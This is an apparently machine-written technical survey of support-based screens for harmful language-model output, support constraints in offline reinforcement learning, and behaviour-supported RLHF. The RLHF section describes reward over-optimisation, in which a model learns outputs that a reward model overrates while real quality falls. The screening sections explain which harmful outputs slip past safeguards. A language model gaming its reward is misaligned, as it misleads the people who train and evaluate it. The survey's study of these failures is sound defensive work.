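# Support-based truncation of language model outputs as a screen for harmful completions

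## What a support-based screen does

A support-based screen lets a language model release only the kinds of text that are well covered by a chosen set of examples. These examples, called reference data, represent acceptable output. They might be logs from a good customer-service desk or a large set of harmless questions and answers. If the model produces something that rarely appears in such data, the screen blocks it or makes the model try again. The designer doesn't need to list harms, because the method assumes that most harmful text is unusual and most acceptable text is familiar.

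### From tokens to completions

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A sampler then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, illustrate a single step with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. The usual conversion is the softmax function,

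$$q(v)=\frac{\exp(s(v)/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(s(u)/\tau)},$$

where s(v) is the score of token v, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At a temperature of 1 the three probabilities come to about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

A completion is the whole text that the model produces in answer to a prompt. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Suppose, for simplicity, that the scores never change and that every completion is three tokens long. Then "a a b" has probability 0.705 × 0.705 × 0.259, or about 0.13, and "c c c" has probability 0.035 × 0.035 × 0.035, or about one in 23,000. A real model recomputes its scores after every token, chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and may generate hundreds of them. Almost any particular long completion is therefore very improbable,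 even a good one, so a low probability is weak evidence of anything unless there is something to compare it with.

### Support, density and coverage

The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives probability above zero. In the toy example, all 27 completions belong to the support, "c c c" as much as "a a b". Density measures how much probability lies at or around a point. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with the standard bell curve. Its support is the entire number line, because the curve never touches zero, yet about 95 percent of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. This interval is a density level set, the smallest region that holds a given share, 1 − α, of the probability. When α is zero, the level set is the full support, and as α grows, the set shrinks towards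 the peaks.

Coverage, by contrast, concerns data. It is a matter of how well the reference data represent a given region of possible outputs, and a region can belong to the support of whatever process generated the data and still go uncovered, because no example from it happened to enter the sample. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a formal relative of this idea, which measures how well a model π̂ covers a data distribution π:

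$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

This is the probability that a response y to a prompt x, drawn from the data distribution, is at least N times as likely under that distribution as under the model, so a small value is good. Kullback–Leibler divergence, the more familiar measure, averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a few extreme cases can dominate it.

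The simplest case has only two possible outputs, one of which occurs with a small probability p. A dataset of 1/p examples will miss the rare output about 37 percent of the time, and a model fitted to that dataset then gives it probability zero. This makes the average divergence infinite, but the coverage measure is only p, since only that share of draws is affected. Both facts matter for a screen, because the model covers nearly all the acceptable output but can never produce one legitimate output.

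Counting the answers in a sample can also miss rare ones. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run one prompt through a model many times and tabulate the answers. The number of distinct answers they observe depends on the number of runs, and they warn that events in the tail may never appear. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, saw a harmful answer to some prompts only after 10,000 or more samples.

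### Why a threshold is unavoidable

Softmax gives every token a positive probability because the exponential in its formula is positive for every score, however low. The strict support of a softmax model therefore contains every string of tokens that fits within the model's length limit, so a rule that blocked only text outside the support would block none of the model's outputs.

Training also discourages a model from giving any word a probability of zero. The penalty for a word that occurs in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A model can avoid very large penalties by giving every word a little probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, therefore treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution of text and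 a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution that spreads a small amount of probability over the whole vocabulary. Softmax remains the standard choice, but Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020), in *Sparse Text Generation*, trained models with entmax, a replacement that can give some words a probability of exactly zero.

In practice, "support" means the set of outputs whose probability is above some threshold. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) defines the programs that a model can "likely" write as those whose probability exceeds a small number ε under some prompt, which excludes programs that the model could write only in theory. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a supported token as one with probability above zero. A softmax model gives every token a probability above zero,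 so this definition, taken literally, admits every token, and anyone who implements it needs a cut-off too.

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that truncating at a high enough probability threshold keeps only tokens that the true distribution supports, provided that the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than a fixed factor. The same threshold unavoidably discards some valid tokens. The true distribution here is that of text as people write it, which includes a good deal of harmful text, so a screen for harm has to replace it with a selected distribution.

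### The screen in four steps

1. **Choose reference data.** Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, built a system called VALID to keep chatbots on topic, and for a medical version they used about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from medical research. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, took about 40,000 harmless examples from three public collections of instructions.
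2. **Estimate what the data cover.** One way is to train a reference model on these data alone and use its probabilities, as VALID does. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (2024) arranges a dataset as a tree of prefixes and looks up which tokens follow a given beginning. Ganguly and colleagues convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close a new text lies to its neighbours among the safe ones.
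3. **Test a candidate.** In VALID the deployed model proposes a completion, and the test computes a likelihood ratio: the completion's probability under the deployed model divided by its probability under the reference model, with an adjustment for length. A ratio above the threshold means rejection. A screen can also act on each token through truncation, which sets the probability of everything outside an allowed set to zero and rescales the rest. In the toy example, a ban on c raises a and b to 0.731 and 0.269 and cuts the 27 possible completions to 8.
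4. **Release, resample or abstain.** A candidate that passes goes to the user. After a failure the system draws another, up to a fixed number of attempts, and if none passes it abstains, meaning that it returns no answer.

### Two assumptions

The procedure works to the extent that harmful outputs lie mostly outside the covered region and benign outputs lie mostly inside it. Anomaly detection has long relied on a similar assumption. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the common premise that normal data are concentrated and anomalies are not, and gives it as the reason for estimating the support of normal data.

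Ganguly and colleagues argue that an attacker's prompt must depart from the regularities of ordinary language to exploit a weakness in the model. This argument gives much less reason to expect that a fluent, harmful answer to an ordinary question will be unusual. Their theory also implies that if 30 percent of harmful text lay outside the support of safe text, a test of membership alone would flag that 30 percent and pass the rest, however much reference data one collected. A screen fitted to reference data that contains harmful examples would miss even more, because it would treat similar text as covered.

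Another problem is that VALID's reference model ignores context. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year," which is a good answer to a question about filing a tax report but bad advice on how often to shower. The reference model gives the sentence the same score in both cases because it scores the answer without the prompt. Leaving out the prompt does, however, keep a manipulative prompt from influencing the score directly.

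Some benign outputs are rare. Ruff and colleagues mention the LaPerm, an uncommon cat breed that falls in a low-probability region of the distribution of cats but is still a cat. Outputs can therefore be harmful or benign and common or rare, which gives four cases. Here "common" and "rare" refer to the reference data, not to how often the deployed model produces such text.

| | Benign | Harmful |
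|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Steps for resetting a password: released, rightly | A fraudulent email asking a customer to confirm bank details, in the wording of genuine ones: released, wrongly |
| **Rare** | Advice on tuning a hurdy-gurdy: rejected, wrongly | A dinner recipe with a poisonous ingredient: rejected, rightly |

The recipe is not far-fetched. Emde and colleagues cite press reports of a meal-planning tool that suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients.

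### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe how well a screen performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful outputs that it rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of benign outputs that it rejects. A screen that stops 150 of 200 harmful completions and 300 of 10,000 benign ones has a detection rate of 75 percent and a false rejection rate of 3 percent. These names avoid the term "false positive", which is used in the literature for opposite errors. Ganguly and colleagues use it for a safe prompt that their system flags, while *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* uses it for an invalid program that a filter lets through. Papers also differ in what they count. Emde and colleagues report a "true rejection rate" for off-topic text, whether or not it is harmful.

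The designer has far more control over the false rejection rate than over the detection rate. If a level set holds a share 1 − α of the reference distribution and is estimated well, it rejects about a share α of new text from the same source. Choosing α therefore sets the false rejection rate in advance, at least for benign output that resembles the reference data. The detection rate depends on where the harmful outputs lie, and harmless reference data contain no information about that. Raising α catches more anomalies and causes more false alarms, as Ruff and colleagues point out. The designer can learn how many more anomalies it catches only from examples of them.

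An overall false rejection rate can also hide errors concentrated in rare cases. If responses to unusual requests make up 2 percent of benign outputs, a screen with a 2 percent false rejection rate might be rejecting all of them.

### How it differs from a harm classifier

The more familiar safeguard is a classifier trained on examples of harm, such as Llama Guard, a language model that sorts prompts and responses into categories of unsafe content. Ganguly and colleagues object that such systems recognise only the kinds of harm their makers have already collected, so an attacker needs just one new kind, while the defender must keep adding to the collection. A support-based screen does not rely on a collection of known harms, and it may catch a novel harm more easily because nothing in the reference data resembles it.

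The objection has some force, since Ruff and colleagues observe that labelled anomalies seldom represent everything that could go wrong. But they also report that adding known anomalies can improve detection considerably. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* found that, for images, the intuition in favour of modelling normal data directly failed when the anomalous examples were natural pictures rather than random noise. A classifier has a particular advantage with the fraudulent email, because the text is ordinary and the difference can be learned only from examples of fraud.

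### A name for several methods

"Support-based screen" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Ruff and colleagues refer to density level set estimation, Hewitt and colleagues to truncation and allowed sets, Emde and colleagues to domain certification, and Ganguly and colleagues to out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the data a system was fitted to. These researchers had different goals, including fluent prose, chatbots that stay on topic and the detection of toxic prompts, so success at one of them is only indirect evidence about rare harmful completions. Dai and colleagues' term "behavior-supported" comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a decision-making system only on recorded data. A central worry in that field is that the system will stray beyond the data.

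## Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a system called an agent. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent usually improves its policy by trying actions and observing the results. In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, it has only a fixed set of recordings, each containing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The policy that produced the recordings is called the behaviour policy. Offline learning suits fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error can injure people, but the agent cannot test its guesses about actions that are not in the recordings.

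### Why unrecorded actions look good

Most of the methods below build on Q-learning. For each state s and action a, Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a and acts as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. For each recording (s, a, r, s′), the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

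The recording contains every quantity here except a′, which ranges over all possible actions in the next state, including actions that never occur in the data. A neural network has to extrapolate from other cases to evaluate those actions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and traced them to three sources. First, there may be no data near the action. Second, where outcomes are partly random, the recordings may misrepresent how often an action leads to each next state. Third, training gives most weight to cases that are common in the data, so the network can be inaccurate on the cases the new policy encounters.

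Taking the maximum over estimated action values favors overestimates, even when the individual estimates are unbiased. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. An online agent would soon try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but, as Fujimoto and colleagues point out, an offline agent collects no new data, so the error stays.

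The rest of this section uses a made-up example in which a warehouse robot reaches a junction and can take the corridor, the ramp or the loading dock. The behaviour policy takes the dock so rarely that the recordings may not include it.

| Action | Behaviour probability | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.60 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Ramp | 0.39 | 7 | 6.9 |
| Dock | 0.01 | 2 | 12 |

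Q-learning picks the largest estimate and sends the robot to the dock, the worst of the three. The error also spreads to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward on the way, the step before the junction gets a target of 10.8 instead of 6.3, and the step before that gets 9.72 instead of 5.67. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error after each round of updates is at most the newly made error plus γ times the largest error carried over from the next state.

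The effect is severe in practice. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm on the same stream of data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but let only one of them choose the actions. The agent that did not choose did worse in every trial. An agent trained on a million steps of expert behavior soon drifted to actions the expert did not take, and its value estimates diverged. Kumar and colleagues found that more expert data did not fix the problem. Data from a random policy caused much less trouble because it included every kind of action. Expert demonstrations can therefore be worse training data than random behavior if they cover fewer actions.

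### The BCQ rule

Batch-constrained Q-learning changes one thing in the target. The maximum runs only over actions that the batch of recordings, B, contains for that state:

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in B}Q(s',a').$$

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic world, this rule finds the best policy that stays within the recordings, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof requires the recordings to continue from every state they reach unless the episode ended there, which is always true of complete episodes. A single recording of an action is enough to show what it does in a deterministic world, but exact values may require unlimited data when outcomes are random.

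Looking up state–action pairs works only if the same states recur. For larger problems, the deep-learning version, BCQ, trains a generative model on the recordings and draws several candidate actions from it. It then adjusts each candidate slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ reduces to imitation if it draws one candidate and makes no adjustment, and to Q-learning if the candidates and adjustments are unlimited.

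When the agent has a short list of possible actions, a simpler test is available. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, train a model G to estimate the behaviour probabilities and keep an action only if

$$\frac{G(a\mid s)}{\max_{\hat a}G(\hat a\mid s)}>\tau.$$

They set τ to 0.3. In the warehouse, the ratios are 1 for the corridor, 0.65 for the ramp and about 0.017 for the dock. The rule drops the dock, and the robot takes the ramp, which is the best action even though the behaviour policy usually chose the corridor. A τ of 0 would keep the dock, and a τ of 0.65 or more would leave only the corridor. An action's probability can fail the test in one state and pass it in another. The dock fails with a probability of 0.01, but in a state with 100 actions at 0.01 each, every action has a ratio of 1 and passes. Min-p sampling applies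 the same kind of test to a language model's tokens.

The benchmark used ten million steps of Atari play, recorded from a partly trained agent that made some of its moves at random. BCQ beat every other method in all nine games. In most of them, however, it only matched the partly trained agent playing without random moves, so the constraint filtered out the noise but led to little improvement beyond that. The paper describes the outcome as closer to "robust imitation" than to true offline learning.

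### Density against support

Kumar and colleagues thought the original BCQ too restrictive because, in effect, it holds the new policy's probabilities close to the old ones. That is a density constraint, and its usual form is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is also common in the training of language models. A support constraint forbids actions that the data do not cover and leaves the agent free among the rest. With β for the behaviour policy and ε for a threshold, it admits the policies

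$$\Pi_\varepsilon=\{\pi:\ \pi(a\mid s)=0\ \text{whenever}\ \beta(a\mid s)<\varepsilon\}.$$

Support and density constraints differ most when the behaviour policy is nearly uniform. The data then cover every action, so a support constraint rules out none of them, while a density constraint still forces the agent to act almost at random.

The policy that maximizes estimated value minus λ times its KL divergence from β chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to β(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ).

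| Rule | Corridor | Ramp | Dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, λ = 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Support constraint, ε = 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A strong penalty barely improves on the behaviour policy, while a weak one leads the robot to choose the dock, whose value is overestimated. No penalty weight raises the probability of choosing the ramp above about 52 percent. The support constraint correctly selects the ramp, but only because ε happens to fall between 0.01 and 0.39.

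Kumar and colleagues prove a bound that makes the role of the threshold explicit. If V* is the best achievable value and V is the value of the learned policy after many rounds, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|V-V^*|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right].$$

Here δ̄ measures the error in fitting the targets on the data, C(Π) grows as the permitted policies move further from the data, and α(Π) is the loss from ruling out good actions. Raising ε reduces C(Π) and increases α(Π). The bound is useful only for the direction of these effects, because the factor in front is 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

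### Putting the constraint into practice

Because nobody knows β exactly, BEAR, the algorithm that Kumar and colleagues built on this analysis, compares a few actions sampled from the new policy with a few from the data, using a distance called maximum mean discrepancy. With so few samples, this distance hardly distinguishes a distribution from a uniform one over the same support, so it restricts support more than density. This observation comes from simulations, and Wu, Wu and colleagues object in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that BEAR relies heavily on it.

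Their own method, SPOT, estimates β directly with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that models the distribution of its training data. SPOT requires the logarithm of β for the chosen action to exceed a threshold. Enforcing this in every state is impractical, so Wu and colleagues enforce it on average over the dataset. The average can exceed the threshold even when some states fall far below it. For example, if the log-probability is −0.5 in nine states and −8 in a tenth, the average is −1.25, which exceeds a threshold of −2, although the action in the tenth state has a behaviour probability of about one in 3,000. Averaging may do little harm when the aim is a high average score, but it is unsuitable for a screen for rare failures.

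SPOT also behaves partly like a density constraint. It gives each action a penalty of −λ log β, which is 0.51λ for the corridor, 0.94λ for the ramp and 4.61λ for the dock, so it still favours the corridor over the ramp although the data cover both. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested SPOT in a grid task where the behaviour policy chose the right move less often as it neared the goal. SPOT did well at first but failed once the wrong moves became common. Their alternative, Only Support Constraint (OSC), applies a fixed penalty outside the support and none inside, so a small error in estimating β near the threshold can switch the whole penalty on or off. OSC therefore uses a diffusion model, which estimated β more accurately, and it did poorly in many environments with an autoencoder instead.

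*Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that limiting a policy's KL divergence from the behaviour policy caps its possible improvement in proportion to the square root of the limit. The paper's method, STR, instead limits how far each step can move from the current policy. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, but probability can keep shifting among the other actions. If the dock is left out and λ is fixed at 5, the ramp's share rises from 39 percent to 48 after one step and 96 after ten. The paper also proves that, with exact values in a finite problem, every step improves the policy until it is the best one within the support. But STR defines support as any probability above zero, so a single recorded trip to the dock would be enough to include it.

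In *Supported Value Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues use a related method that acts on the value estimates instead of the policy. They push the estimate for every action the data doesn't cover down to the lowest possible value and update the rest as usual. They tested the method in a small maze after deleting all rightward moves in one corner from the data. The agent learned the best route that the remaining data allowed, which differed from the best route through the maze. Even a support constraint that works perfectly therefore excludes good actions that are missing from the data.

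Gao and colleagues report the following totals on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. On each dataset, random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert scores 100. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to a standard algorithm, and IQL avoids evaluating unrecorded actions.

| Method | Nine locomotion datasets | Six maze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 466.7 | 91.6 |
| BCQ | 602.0 | 142.8 |
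| TD3+BC | 677.4 | 120.2 |
| IQL | 692.4 | 378.6 |
| SPOT | 773.0 | 359.6 |
| OSC | 818.2 | 374.3 |

Methods with looser constraints did better on the locomotion tasks, where OSC averaged 91 per dataset and BCQ averaged 67. In the mazes, the differences between IQL, SPOT and OSC are smaller than OSC's spread of 44 points. This comparison omits BEAR, but the paper on value regularization reports scores for it totalling about 309 on the same nine tasks, well below imitation. Kumar and colleagues had found that BEAR outperformed BCQ in their own tests, so using a support constraint evidently does not guarantee that a given implementation will work.

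### The survival instinct

These scores measure how well an agent performs its task, but a stranger result bears on safety. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained agents on datasets after replacing the rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. One Hopper dataset came from a mediocre policy that kept the robot upright for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. Agents trained on it with the ATAC algorithm stayed upright for more than 997 steps with each of the wrong rewards, but for only 808 with the true one. A reward of zero gives an agent no reason to stay upright, and the negated reward penalises staying upright.

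The explanation is that ATAC is pessimistic. It evaluates a policy by a low estimate of its value, which penalises paths that lead out of the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a different problem from the one its designer posed. It maximises whatever reward the data contain, subject to staying within the support of the data over the long run. They call this tendency to stay within the support the survival instinct. Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls, so a policy can remain within them for long only if the robot keeps hopping. Plain imitation doesn't account for where its actions lead, so it can choose an action covered by the data at every step and still reach a state where the recordings end.

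The safety guarantee has two conditions on the data:

- The data cover only safe states.
- Some safe policy exists that stays within the support of the data.

Given these conditions and enough data and pessimism, the agent will with high probability visit only safe states, whatever the reward. The theory also assumes that the data cover everything an optimal policy would do. Good performance under a wrong reward also requires what Li and colleagues call positive bias, meaning that any policy that stays within the data and scores well on the wrong reward must also score well on the true one.

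To meet the first condition before training on wrong rewards, the researchers deleted the moments when the robot fell, because otherwise "the agent can stay within support by falling". They likewise removed every step that carried a safety cost from the data for a safety benchmark of 16 simulated navigation tasks. ATAC then kept within the cost limit on 9 tasks. The best specialised method for each task, which had all the data and was given the limit, did so on 7. On the four tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC incurred between 2.8 and 6 times the permitted cost. This may be partly because deleting unsafe steps one by one does not ensure that the remaining data contains a safe route.

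The effect was weaker or absent on other data. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so survival does not indicate quality, and agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. The reward also mattered more in datasets pooled from many policies, which offered more ways to stay within the data. Not every algorithm showed the tendency. On one pooled Hopper dataset with zero rewards, agents trained with CQL, a popular method, lasted only 25 steps, against 197 for the behaviour policy.

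For a screen, this suggests that more reference data are not always better. Wider coverage admits more good behaviour but weakens any protection from a narrow, well-chosen selection. Li and colleagues see a possible use in teaching a system to avoid hateful speech without first collecting examples of it. They also warn that an agent trained this way would keep the social biases in its data, and that new reward labels could not easily remove them.

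### Starting from a safe behaviour policy

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) explicitly assume in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that the data is safe. They observe that the constraints of ordinary offline learning "do not imply safety", since an ordinary dataset can contain unsafe states. Their behaviour policy must stay within a set of safe states and vary its actions enough to explore that set, but it need not be good at the task. It can come from a hand-built controller or from a dataset without unsafe transitions.

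An agent that has never met an unsafe outcome has nothing to tell it that an untried action is risky. The method therefore replaces the maximum in the target with a softer average, weighted by the behaviour policy:

$$r+\gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a'}\tilde\beta(a'\mid s')\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s',a')}{\lambda}\right),$$

where β̃ is the behaviour policy mixed with a small uniform share. At the warehouse junction, with λ = 5 and a negligible uniform share, this average is about 6.0, where the plain maximum is 12 and the best true value is 7.

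Despite its name, the method uses a KL penalty, so it is a density constraint in the sense used above. Its policy formula gives every action some probability because of the uniform share, including actions the behaviour policy never takes. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the policy still has a small chance of visiting unsafe states, and that a behaviour policy fitted to safe data may itself stray into them.

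Their tests are small. On FrozenLake, a 16-square grid with holes, the method learned faster and more steadily than standard Q-learning from the same behaviour policy, and both ended up better than that policy. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the method reached the best possible performance with discrete actions, while most of the comparison methods failed or were unstable. It generally kept the pole closer to upright than other methods with similar scores. In the most restricted settings, where the estimate of the behaviour policy was poor, its scores were low and its value estimates were inaccurate. The results suggest that an agent can improve on a safe policy without unsafe exploration, but the tests don't show how to obtain such a policy for a harder task.

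### Reliable values and safe actions

A support constraint makes value estimates more reliable by confining the agent to actions for which it has evidence. The estimate for the ramp is close to 7 because the robot has taken the ramp many times. Suppose that the ramp is quick because it crosses a walkway used by staff, and that the reward counts only delivery time. The estimate is still accurate and the data still cover the ramp, so BCQ with τ at 0.3 and a support constraint with ε at 0.05 both keep it. The robot then takes the ramp on every visit, whereas the behaviour policy took it on 39 percent. The KL penalty with λ at 5, which seemed too conservative earlier, would have held the figure to 47 percent. Letting the agent choose freely within the support raises benchmark scores, but it can also turn an occasional harmful action into a regular one.

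## Support constraints in the training of language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. Because the reward model learns only from the kinds of response that people compared, its scores can be badly wrong for other kinds. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar problem with actions that are missing from its data. Unlike an offline agent, the language model keeps producing new responses as it trains, but people don't judge them, so an overrated response stays overrated and training makes it more common. The score then keeps rising while the real quality falls, which is known as reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

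The terms of offline reinforcement learning carry over in two ways, depending on whether an action is a token or a whole completion.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Token by token | Whole completions |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt and the text so far (the prefix) | Prompt |
| Action | Next token | Completion |
| Behaviour policy | Next-token probabilities in a dataset | Completion probabilities of the starting model |
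| Estimate that fails outside the data | Learned reward, and values derived from it | Learned reward |

One source of extrapolation error disappears, because adding a given token to a given prefix always produces the same longer prefix.

### An early case

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, adapted IQL, the method that avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, to text. Their version, ILQL, trains GPT-2 small to estimate Q(h, a), the value of adding token a to the text h, and V(h), the value of the text so far. V(h) should match the best Q(h, a) among the tokens in the data. ILQL approximates this maximum by fitting V to the recorded tokens with a lopsided squared error:

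$$L(u)=|\tau-\mathbb 1(u<0)|\,u^2,\qquad u=Q(h,a)-V(h).$$

When τ is 0.5, V converges to the average recorded value. As τ approaches 1, the loss penalises underestimates far more than overestimates, so V approaches the best recorded value. The support constraint is implicit because this step uses only recorded tokens.

The constraint is weaker when the model generates text. ILQL takes β, an ordinary language model fitted to the data, and reweights its tokens:

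$$\pi(a\mid h)\propto\beta(a\mid h)\,\exp\big(c\,[Q(h,a)-V(h)]\big),$$

where c sets the strength. Since β gives a little probability even to tokens that the data never contain, it can propose a token whose Q value is wrong. Suppose such a token has a probability of 0.0001 and a mistaken advantage, Q − V, of 10, while every other token has an advantage of zero. With c at 1, the model would choose the bad token 69 percent of the time. Snell and colleagues found that it often helps to trim the tail of β, for instance with top-p sampling, or to train Q to give low values to tokens outside the data. They preferred to train Q because that needed less tuning.

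One experiment with ILQL measured harmful text directly. A model trained with ILQL on both toxic and non-toxic comments produced fewer toxic outputs than a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the non-toxic comments alone. The fine-tuned model is closer to a support-based screen because it relies on a clean selection of text. The ILQL model's support included toxic comments because its training data did, so the reward must have steered the model away from them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using labelled examples of harm than for relying on a support constraint.

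### Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization

Dai and colleagues built a support constraint into RLHF. In their method, BSPO, the behaviour policy β is the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data. Its support is meant to identify the text that the reward model can evaluate.

They estimate β with a reward model that has two output layers. One scores the whole response, and the other predicts each next token, as in an ordinary language model. The network, called ScoreLM, trains on both tasks by minimising

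$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)-\alpha\log\beta(a_t\mid x,a_{<t}),$$

averaged over the data. Here y_w is the preferred response to prompt x, y_l is the other response, σ is the logistic function and α is 0.01. The second task hardly affected the accuracy of the scores.

A token counts as supported if β gives it a probability above 0.0001, and a single unsupported token makes a response unsupported. To test this rule, the researchers paired responses produced during RLHF with responses from the initial model. They checked whether the reward model preferred the same response as a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. The two models agreed on 75.9 percent of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1 percent of pairs with unsupported ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. This difference of about 18 points was about 9 and 16 points in two repetitions.

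BSPO penalises unsupported tokens as Mao and colleagues' value regularization penalises unsupported actions, by lowering their estimated value:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\,Q(s',a') & \text{if }\beta(a\mid s)>\varepsilon,\\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Q_min is below any value a response could actually receive, so training makes an unsupported token less likely no matter how well the finished response scores. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this procedure leads to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. In practice unsupported tokens become rare but remain possible, so BSPO alone cannot guarantee that a released response contains none, as truncation at release can.

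For the main experiments, the researchers used the gold model to relabel 30,000 examples and trained reward models of three sizes on them. They then trained Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following language model, against each reward model. With BSPO, the gold score rose along with the reward model's score at all three sizes. Most of the alternatives over-optimised the reward model, and when the traditional methods did so, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply.

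The researchers also tried KL penalties of several strengths. With these, the gold score rose only while the trained model stayed close to the initial model, whereas BSPO moved further from it, as measured by KL divergence, without over-optimising. A KL penalty penalises distance from the initial model, but the region where the reward model is reliable need not be centred there.

A further test used GPT-4o instead of the gold model to judge each trained model against the initial one. WCO, one of the alternatives, uses the lowest score from several reward models.

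| Method | Win rate after 79 steps | Win rate after 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well. Improvement was slower at 0.001, which probably excluded good tokens, and at 0.0000001, which probably admitted bad ones.

All these experiments measured reward over-optimisation, and none counted harmful outputs. BSPO's notion of support also differs from the one a screen needs, because preference data contain rejected responses as well as preferred ones, and the reward model has evidence about both. A harmful response made entirely of supported tokens incurs no penalty, so only the reward can discourage it. Dai and colleagues also warn that an unusual prompt may have no supported response. A screen would have to abstain in that case, even if the request was harmless.

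### Why a KL penalty permits rare, large departures

The KL divergence of a trained policy π from its starting model π₀ averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π₀ over the responses that π produces. A response therefore counts only as often as π produces it, and the logarithm shrinks large ratios. If a response becomes ten million times as likely, its logarithm is only about 16. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio itself:

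$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\tfrac12\left(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]-1\right).$$

The two measures can disagree enormously about the same change.

| Change in the model | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary answers go from 50% each to 77% and 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| An answer goes from one in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 50,000 |

A KL penalty charges the same for a mild shift between two familiar answers as for making a nearly unheard-of answer routine.

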